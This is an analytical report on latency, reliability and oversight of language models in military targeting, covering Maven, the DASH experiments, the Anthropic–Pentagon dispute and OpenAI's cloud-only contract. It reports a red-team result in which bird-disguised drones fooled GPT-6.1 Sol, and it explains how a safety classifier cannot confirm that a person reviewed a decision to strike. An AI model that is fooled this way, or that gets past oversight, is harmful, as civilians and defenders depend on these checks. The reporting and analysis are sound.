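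The most informative study of a defensive task comes from the Rochester Institute of Technology. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulates four defending drones that must keep two or four intruders out of a protected area for 40 seconds. It builds on *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model gives each robot a role, such as guarding or intercepting, and conventional controllers steer the robots.

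Ullah and colleagues measured how long the models took to reply, but paused the simulation during each call so that only the quality of the decisions would affect the result. The last column below shows how many decisions each model could make one after another in 40 seconds if the clock kept running.

| Study and model | Time per reply | Did the simulation wait? | Decisions in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
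| Autenrieb and Ostermann, GPT-4o mini | 1–2 seconds | Not stated | 20 to 40 |
| Ullah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.0 seconds (median) | Yes | 20 |
| Ullah and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.7 seconds (median) | Yes | 7 |

The paused simulation allowed one decision per simulated second, or 40 in all. On the scale Ullah and colleagues suggest, an intruder flying at 20 metres per second would cover 114 metres while GPT-6.1 Sol produced a typical reply. A stronger model's delay is still a serious drawback for this kind of drone defence.

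The study also compared three ways of dividing the work among defenders. When a single model commanded all the defenders, intruders got through in 32% of episodes. When each defender's model adjusted its bids for tasks and a conventional auction algorithm made the assignments, intruders got through in 15%. Without the auction, the figure was 29%, largely because several defenders often chased the same intruder. All three teams used language models, so the comparison does not show whether the auction would have done as well without them.

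In the best team, the models could only choose from preset options and could not drop a known intruder. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could set the weights of the bidding formula, the breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. This suggests that letting a language model tune a solver is risky, at least with a cheap model. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better with the same control. Against four intruders on a perfect network, its team had breaches in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheaper model. But when the cheaper model was restricted to the preset options, its team also had breaches in only 7 episodes, and it replied almost three times as fast.

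The stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, helped most when the information was unreliable. When one defender sent false positions, the team it commanded let intruders through in 4 of 60 episodes, compared with 22 of 60 under the cheaper model. GPT-6.1 Sol also distinguished birds and civilian drones from attackers in photographs and lost no defenders to them. A solver that receives only positions and speeds can't make that distinction, although a narrow image classifier might.

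The same ability gave attackers a new way to deceive the model. When Ullah and colleagues replaced the pictures of intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the intruders from pursuit in about 60% of its decisions. The disguise was obvious, since two of the four pictures showed a person holding the drone. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn that some intruders might be disguised as birds cut the share to between 0% and 25%. An intelligence officer could supply that sentence hours before an attack. These tests used only five starting positions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

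## Maven Smart System: language models in targeting that takes minutes to hours

The US military already uses frontier language models for targeting in a real war, through a platform called Maven Smart System that Palantir develops for the Pentagon. The platform helps staff find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

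### What Maven combines and what the language model adds

Before Maven, staff gathered information from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources by 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the project at its start, estimated that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

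Narrow software performs many of the tasks on that map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

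None of this requires a language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, so frontier models probably contributed little to that reduction in staff.

The language model works mainly with text. Analysts can question it in plain language, give it documents to read, and build assistants that draw on the military's data. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. Maven has used Claude for this work, although the Pentagon moved to replace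 it in 2026 because of a contract dispute.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets.

The volume of text is one reason to want language models in Maven. Officials say the system processes about six million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would each need eight hours to read that much. It is unclear how much of the text goes through a language model.

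### The six steps and how long each can wait

US doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how much delay each step can tolerate when the target is a vehicle.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does most of the work | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or reports reveal a possible target | Computer vision, with language models searching text | Minutes, if the target stays put |
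| Fix | Analysts establish what it is and where | People, with help from both kinds of model | Seconds to minutes |
| Track | Sensors keep the target in view | Narrow tracking software and sensor operators | About a second between updates |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, check the rules and the risk to civilians, and seek approval | Ranking software, language models and people | Minutes |
| Engage | A crew fires, and the weapon steers itself or follows their guidance | People and narrow guidance software | Seconds to call off the strike, far less for steering |
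| Assess | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again | People, with help from both kinds of model | Minutes to hours |

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher fires and then stays in place for ten minutes. An aircraft 50 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, needs 200 seconds to reach it. If a language-model agent prepares the options in ten reasoning steps of 16 seconds each, that takes another 160 seconds and leaves four minutes for people to confirm the target, check for civilians and approve the strike. An agent that needed only one step would leave them almost six and a half minutes. The slower agent is still fast enough to be useful, but its latency leaves less time for human checks.

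If the truck is moving at 60 kilometres per hour, it covers 2.7 kilometres during the ten steps. The choice of aircraft would probably still be sound if tracking software kept the truck in view. But the check for civilians might be out of date, because the truck could have reached a village, so someone would have to repeat the check just before the crew fired.

### What officials and reporters say about the Iran war

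The main evidence on how Maven performs in combat comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Manson, interviewed for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Central Command said publicly that it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that AI tools had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. Central Command did not name the tools, but Manson's own reporting identified them as Maven and Claude.

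Officials have since named Maven and, according to Terrill, say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The evidence for Claude's role in the war still comes mainly from reporters.

Manson also says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book for a fivefold gain in targeting speed, and the two figures probably come from the same source. It is unclear what "processing" a target includes or how anyone measured the gain, so the figure is best treated as an insider's estimate.

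Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, about the length of a single reasoning step. But copies of a model can work on different targets at the same time, so a system that spent ten minutes on each target could still process 5,000 a day by working on about 35 at once. Latency determines how long each target waits, but the daily total depends mostly on how many copies the military can run, so even a slow model can greatly increase the number of strikes.

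US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. By 31 March, the 32nd day of the war, the administration put the total at 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). That is about 340 a day, so the limit was presumably something other than software, such as aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth striking.

These totals are also weak evidence about dynamic targeting. Staff had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, and the totals do not separate those from targets found later. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, concludes that the military's AI systems significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success. He describes most of those systems as narrow, and the language models' share of the gain is uncertain.

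### A tool that promises options "within seconds"

In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, which would give AI agents a larger part in targeting. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents, are working on it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The department says Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously.

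The announcement gives no measured times and does not specify when timing starts. If it starts when a commander asks for options, even a slow model could meet the goal, because agents that scan continuously can reason in advance and store the results. If it starts when a new report arrives, one 16-second step might meet the goal, but a ten-step analysis would not.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* raises doubts about reliability, citing a 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so Sikka argues that it cannot avoid errors on a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. Reasoning tokens weaken this argument, because a model can generate more of them for a harder problem. But generating them takes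 time, so delivering options within seconds limits how much computation the model can do.

Oversight may be harder to fix than speed. A defence intelligence official not directly affiliated with Agent Network told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

Commanders who make every decision may still depend on the agents for their options. If an agent suggests three ways to strike a vehicle but doesn't suggest waiting until it has left a crowded street, a hurried commander may not think of waiting.

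### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The most detailed public figures on machine-made battle options come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools, and the Air Force compares the tools' output with plans that military crews make by traditional methods. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two experiments, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) is the official account of the third.

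| Experiment | Problem | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Battle-management decisions | Baseline | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, 2025 | How to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; one tool's options about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Mixed problems involving air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under a minute; best tool's options 97% valid |

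In DASH-2, the exercise described earlier, some of the software's options relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense calculates that the software was 400 times faster, which is correct for options per second, but the wait for a set of options fell by a factor of 120. Major General Robert Claude said people would need to check the options for the foreseeable future.

Those checks could use up much of the time saved. If an expert needs two minutes for each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three. With 70% of the options valid, an expert who stopped at the first valid one would need about three minutes on average. But that assumes the expert spots every bad option, and the errors in DASH-2 were subtle.

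The Department of War's announcement was more upbeat than the general, as The War Zone noted. It said the software was about as accurate as people, which is compatible with the general's account if people also made many mistakes. The department also said that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem from each tool, far more than anyone could review. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in a statement that DefenseScoop published that the software ranked the solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the changing situation. Staff would probably look only at the top few, and the ranking would eliminate the rest without a human check.

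The 97% figure from DASH-3 needs several qualifications, most of which Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). It is the score of the best tool, whose developers had cleaned up the briefing data for the software. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and one participant had no experience with electronic warfare, so the crews' 48% is probably a poor guide to how trained planners perform in their own field. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan.

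The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, the general's example of what the DASH-2 software got wrong. Staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand instead. The high score therefore does not show that the tools had learned to match sensors to the weather.

The Air Force has not said which tools used language models, but Ohlund's warning that such models may not know military jargon suggests that some did. A one-minute limit would allow three 16-second reasoning steps, so a reasoning model could have met it.

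Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results from a larger exercise in May 2026 again pointed to much faster decisions, although the analysis was not finished. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the organisers designed the latest round of experiments so that tools could move to the classified networks where crews would use them.

### Whether people still have time to check

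Language models can be safer in slower targeting than in missile defence because people have time to catch mistakes, but only if commanders keep that time for checking. In the launcher example, a faster agent gave people almost two and a half extra minutes. A commander could use them to check the target again, or could strike sooner and move on to the next one.

More targets also leave less time to check each one. If 20 people each spent an eight-hour shift a day only checking targets, they would have just under ten minutes of one person's time per target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than two minutes at 5,000. The military could add staff, but one of Maven's main attractions is that it needs fewer.

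Some published estimates of the time available for human review are too pessimistic. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, puts it at under 48 seconds per target in the Iran war, evidently by dividing the first 12 hours by about 900 strikes. This calculation assumes that one person reviewed the targets one after another and that nobody had reviewed any of them before the war.

Accounts from people who have used the system are better evidence. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. One person's experience cannot establish how common this is, but it suggests that approval can become a habit even when nobody has ordered the staff to hurry.

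A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but each one can be harder to catch. When Maven first sent its algorithms to Somalia, the labels flickered on and off and marked far too many objects, Manson told Hendrix, and analysts soon stopped using them. Nobody was likely to over-trust a tool that was so obviously bad. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, a checker sees about 32 sound options for every bad one and gets used to agreeing.

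Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. On that evidence, human checks can come under pressure even when decisions take minutes.

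The military replies that commanders make every final decision. Manson's reporting supports this for the decision to strike, but people have had a shrinking role earlier in the process. In 2023 and 2024 she found that the staff developing Maven counted six points in their decision cycle where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. She points out that US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard is looser than military leaders' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop.

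Maven may also improve oversight. The system tags each piece of data, so investigators could trace how a target reached the screen, and headquarters can see much more of what is happening at the front. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. This is plausible where the time saved is the hours staff used to spend moving data between systems, because that work added little judgement. But a record of who clicked "accept" is useful mainly after a strike. To judge the checks made before a strike, outsiders would need to know how long staff spend on each target, how many independent sources they consult and how often they reject a recommendation.

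The evidence on Maven's results is not reassuring, though little of it concerns language models. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm. Democracy Now! reported in March that a US strike on a girls' school in Iran had killed more than 170 people, most of them children, and that the Pentagon had opened an inquiry into whether Maven had played a part. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an answer.

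Serious targeting errors also happened long before Maven. In Afghanistan in 2001, US troops were calling in a strike when their device's battery ran out, Manson told Hendrix. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A language model given those coordinates could have drafted a strike on them within seconds. It might also have detected that they matched the troops' position, but only if it had that position and instructions to compare the two.

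## The 2026 dispute over missile defence and OpenAI's cloud-only contract

When the military uses Claude in Maven, it has minutes or hours to make a decision. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what else the military could do with the model. Part of the dispute was about how to shoot down a missile when there may be only 90 seconds to act.

The dispute grew out of contracts that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). A month later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the department's AI work and began to renegotiate the terms. He wanted them to allow any lawful use of the models. Anthropic wanted to rule out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous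 weapons, which it defines as weapons that choose and attack targets with nobody involved.

### The question about an incoming missile

Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. He wrote that in early December Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about an attack on the United States with hypersonic missiles that Claude could help stop. A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official told the Post that Amodei in effect offered to work something out if the Pentagon called. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let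 the military use Claude for missile defence.

Michael gave his own account to Pirate Wires (2026) in March, describing three months of presenting Anthropic with scenarios. In one, an automated laser shoots down hundreds of drones attacking a base at night while the soldiers sleep. In another, the military has 90 seconds to respond to approaching hypersonic missiles. He said Anthropic was open to an exception in both cases but told him to call each time he needed another. He objected that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need.

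The two sides therefore agree that Claude could have had some part in missile defence, but disagree about whether Anthropic offered that permission in advance or case by case. Anthropic told NBC News that every version of the contract language it proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses (*Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*). If so, nobody would have needed to call the company for permission. The draft contracts could settle the point, but neither side appears to have published them.

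A call to Anthropic would have achieved little in 90 seconds anyway. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. Its staff could have answered a question about the contract but could not have switched Claude on or off.

Claude could still refuse, because Anthropic trains it to decline some tasks. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the court that lives could be lost if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and offered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A faster model would not remove this worry about reliability, because it could still refuse.

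The missile question soured the relationship but probably did not end the talks. The Atlantic's source said that on 27 February the Pentagon agreed to drop loophole phrases such as "as appropriate" from its pledges, but that the deal then failed because the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans (excerpted in skybrian's digest, *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*). Michael told Pirate Wires that the real trigger was an Anthropic executive asking how US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes that account too. On 4 March Michael still wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

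By then the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Courts have split over whether this was lawful. On 27 August a California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, as reported in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two designations rest on different laws, and the appeals court held that the designation it reviewed did not require any bad motive on Anthropic's part.

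Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude would be good at missile defence.

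### What 90 seconds allows

Michael tied the 90 seconds to Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. He argued that the system needs automation because the military cannot station people in space to see, target and shoot a missile in that time. On a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he added that an operator might not be able to tell by eye what to hit. He considered the risk low because the system would be firing in space at something already attacking.

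This is a good argument for automation, and navies accepted a version of it when they installed Phalanx. But it is not a reason to prefer a language model. If people are too slow, the military needs something faster, and a reasoning model is among the slowest kinds of software it could choose.

The claim that people are too slow is also too broad. Michael did not break the 90 seconds down, but the figure roughly fits an attempt to hit an intercontinental missile while its engines are still burning. That phase lasts about three to five minutes, and satellites need part of it to detect the launch and work out the missile's course. Suppose the 90 seconds covers everything after that, and the nearest interceptor is 200 kilometres away and averages 4 kilometres per second. Its flight would take 50 seconds, leaving 40 for the decision.

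A person cannot calculate an intercept in 40 seconds, but could approve or veto one that software had calculated. Patriot crews have had less time than that. A language model could complete two 16-second reasoning steps with 8 seconds to spare, but a ten-step agent would need 160 seconds and would be too late. Twenty missiles at once would be much harder for a person, who would have two seconds for each. Copies of a model could work on all twenty at once if something else stopped them all from choosing the same interceptor.

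Michael named two jobs for AI in this system: telling decoys from warheads, and choosing a weapon to suit the missile's trajectory. The table adds a third question, which he did not raise in these interviews.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Is this object a warhead or a decoy? | Its heat, radar reflection and motion | About 20 minutes, while an intercontinental missile's payload coasts through space |
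| Which weapon should engage it? | The missile's path and the interceptors' positions | Seconds |
| Is this launch an attack at all? | Sensor data, notices of planned launches, intelligence reports | Under a minute, if the interceptor must strike while the engines burn |

Missiles generally release decoys after their engines stop, so software mostly has to tell decoys from warheads during the long coast through space, when a 16-second delay matters much less. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in a vacuum, so the software has to find small differences in their measurements. That is a task for a specialised classifier, and it does not obviously require a language model.

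A language model's general knowledge might help against a kind of decoy missing from the classifier's training data. It might also mislead the model, as it did in the Rochester experiment, when drones built from stuffed birds fooled GPT-6.1 Sol.

Choosing a weapon is the assignment problem from the German experiment, and conventional algorithms already handle inputs like trajectories well.

General reasoning could help most with the third question. In 1995 Russian radar crews treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible attack, although Norway had announced the launch in advance. They could not determine the rocket's purpose from sensor data alone. A language model could have done most of the reading days earlier, then connected the launch with Norway's notice. But this final comparison would have to be very reliable, since an error could mean shooting down a harmless rocket or letting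 a warhead through.

That judgement could also affect retaliation. The Pentagon told the Post that a person will remain in the loop for every decision on using nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, said the harder question is how much AI will influence that person's decision. If a model wrongly identified an attack within the 90 seconds, later decisions would be based on that error, even if the model controlled no weapons.

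### Reliability, readiness and testing

Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons rests on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. But he also wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

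Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reached a similar conclusion about readiness. In a comment that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he wrote that no language model "in its current form" belongs in a fully lethal autonomous weapon, and called it ludicrous to suggest otherwise. The comment is short and offers little argument, so it carries weight mainly because Shanahan spent years trying to get the armed forces to use AI.

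Both men were judging the models of early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Horowitz's objection about testing should last longer, because a better model still needs tests that can show how often it fails. To be 95% confident that a model made a fatal error in fewer than one engagement in a thousand, the Pentagon would need about 3,000 independent trials without such an error. At 16 seconds each, one copy of the model could finish them in just over 13 hours, so latency would hardly slow the testing. Writing 3,000 trials that resemble real attacks would be difficult, because an enemy will try to do something the testers left out.

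Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* makes the same point using Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo collected data over millions of miles of driving and tested its cars under human supervision, yet they still work only in places it has mapped. Nobody has done anything comparable for general-purpose models in combat.

Horowitz also doubts that the Pentagon was asking for what Anthropic refused. He told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to develop weapons that ran on language models, and that the company was worried about a possible future request. He thinks the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" made matters worse, because nobody knows exactly what it covers.

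Pentagon officials' statements partly support him. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Michael was less categorical a week later, saying on the podcast that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". The Pentagon had also launched a $100 million prize for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and Anthropic entered a proposal, according to Transformer. The Pentagon most likely wanted more autonomy in its weapons and did not want a contract to limit which software might provide it later, but that falls well short of a plan to put Claude in an interceptor.

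None of these objections is mainly about latency. In the published accounts of the talks, neither side seems to have asked how long Claude would take to answer. Michael's scenario assumed that Claude would be quick enough, and Anthropic's reply did not depend on Claude being too slow.

### OpenAI's cloud-only contract

OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company's main technical safeguard against autonomous weapons is to run its models only in the cloud and not supply them for edge devices. OpenAI argues that this makes it impossible to use its models in fully autonomous weapons,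 which would need a model at the edge.

OpenAI also keeps control of the safety software around its models, including classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances monitor it.

OpenAI's published weapons clause is weaker than the company's summary of it. The clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and its requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement is open to interpretation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* observed that the commitment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to human responsibility for the use of force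 closely followed existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's prohibition.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the weapons policies in force when they signed it, even if the department later relaxes them. The published text supports this only in part, because it dates the directive to January 2023 in the sentence about testing but refers to department policy without a date in the sentence about human control. A rewritten directive that required less human control might therefore permit more uses, unless an unpublished part of the contract prevents it.

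The cloud limit therefore matters a good deal, but outsiders cannot check its wording. OpenAI described the limit in its own words without quoting a clause that contains it. The Intercept obtained the February amendment through a lawsuit, but the government had redacted the whole section on system oversight. The readable parts show that OpenAI's engineers may work at combatant commands and in theatres of operations.

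A second article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), reports that another document included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The full contract has not been published.

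#### Whether a cloud model can direct a weapon

Horowitz is fairly sympathetic to the cloud–edge distinction. He starts from the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no human intervention once activated. Militaries want such weapons largely for places where the enemy jams communications. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, can finish the last kilometre of an attack alone after losing their link. A weapon that must work without a link cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre.

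The argument is sound for weapons that must work alone. But the definition depends on whether a person intervenes, and a weapon can have a data link with no person at the other end. Suppose a cloud model takes 16 seconds to choose a target for a drone and sends it the location. The enemy jams the link when the drone is a kilometre from the target. A small vision model on board then guides the drone for the remaining 33 seconds, at 30 metres per second. If nobody approved the cloud model's choice of target, keeping that model off the drone did not keep a person in control.

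Anthropic considered and rejected a cloud-only limit before OpenAI adopted one. During Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, someone suggested that the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. According to The Atlantic's source, Anthropic reasoned that the boundary was "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks can connect drones to data centres and armed forces will want to keep the best models within reach. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the report, adds that the Pentagon's own cloud programme aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting. The Atlantic's source saw little ethical difference between a model that makes battlefield decisions from a server in Virginia and one that makes them in the war zone.

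OpenAI's other safeguards might catch some of these uses, but a source told The Verge, in reporting cited by Transformer, that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. The classifier has access only to what passes through the model, and a message stating that an officer has approved a target looks the same whether or not the officer reviewed it.

Horowitz's reasoning fits missile defence, the case Michael raised, least well. An interceptor in orbit would probably get its first warning from other satellites, so it would need a working link from the start. Even through a relay in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, a question and its answer would spend only about half a second in transit. An enemy could attack the links, which is a good reason to put fallback software aboard. But while the links worked, a cloud-only arrangement would not physically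 stop a model on the ground from directing interceptors in space. Preventing that would depend on the contract's wording, OpenAI's monitoring and the Pentagon's own rules.

The cloud-only requirement also does little to limit speed. In the 16-second step, the model spends 15 seconds writing, so running it aboard the weapon would save only the transit time. Moving it might even slow it down, because a weapon has less room and power for computing hardware. If OpenAI made its cloud models ten times faster, they could do more in a short engagement while still running in the cloud.

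#### Whether the terms have changed

OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, but the new wording it published deals with surveillance. In July it applied a set of national security principles to its existing work with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeats the three prohibitions and does not mention the cloud. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the ban on directing autonomous weapons. There is no public sign that OpenAI has dropped the cloud limit, but these later statements do not confirm that it still applies.

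It is also unclear whether other companies work under the same limit. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, leaving out Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. If one supplier allows its models at the edge, the Pentagon could use that supplier for weapons and keep OpenAI for planning.

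### A delay set by rule

Some people want a minimum time for lethal decisions, however fast the software becomes. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She worries that an operator with less time than that can approve a recommendation without being able to judge it.

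She takes the number mainly from research on drivers who resume control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and further time adds less. Studies of combat identification supply an upper limit, because delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made soldiers noticeably worse at telling who was who.

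Viteznik acknowledges that the evidence is indirect. A driver looks up at a road, while an officer may have to compare a radio intercept with a satellite image. Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is wrong but not to find out what. She also concedes that the delay might not have prevented the 2003 Tornado shootdown.

The rule would not cover the fastest defences. Viteznik exempts systems that engage incoming munitions, such as Trophy and C-RAM, because physics sets their deadlines and their targets are projectiles. The same reasoning would exempt the interceptors in Michael's scenario. Commanders could also waive the delay when they had an operational need.

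The main objection to a delay is that an enemy without such a rule could act first. Viteznik accepts that a five-second floor would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. She replies that US forces already operate with delays from slow links and limited computing power, and that the exclusions exempt defences that cannot wait.

How much the rule's delay matters depends on the target. A fast attack boat moving at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds, which would rarely matter to a warship that had detected it several kilometres away. The delay matters much more when one operator must approve many attacks in a row. Twenty decisions would add 100 seconds, and in a fight between two drone swarms the side that waited could lose many of its drones in that time. Commanders would probably use the waiver in those fights, which answers much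 of the objection about tempo but also removes the protection where people are under the most pressure.

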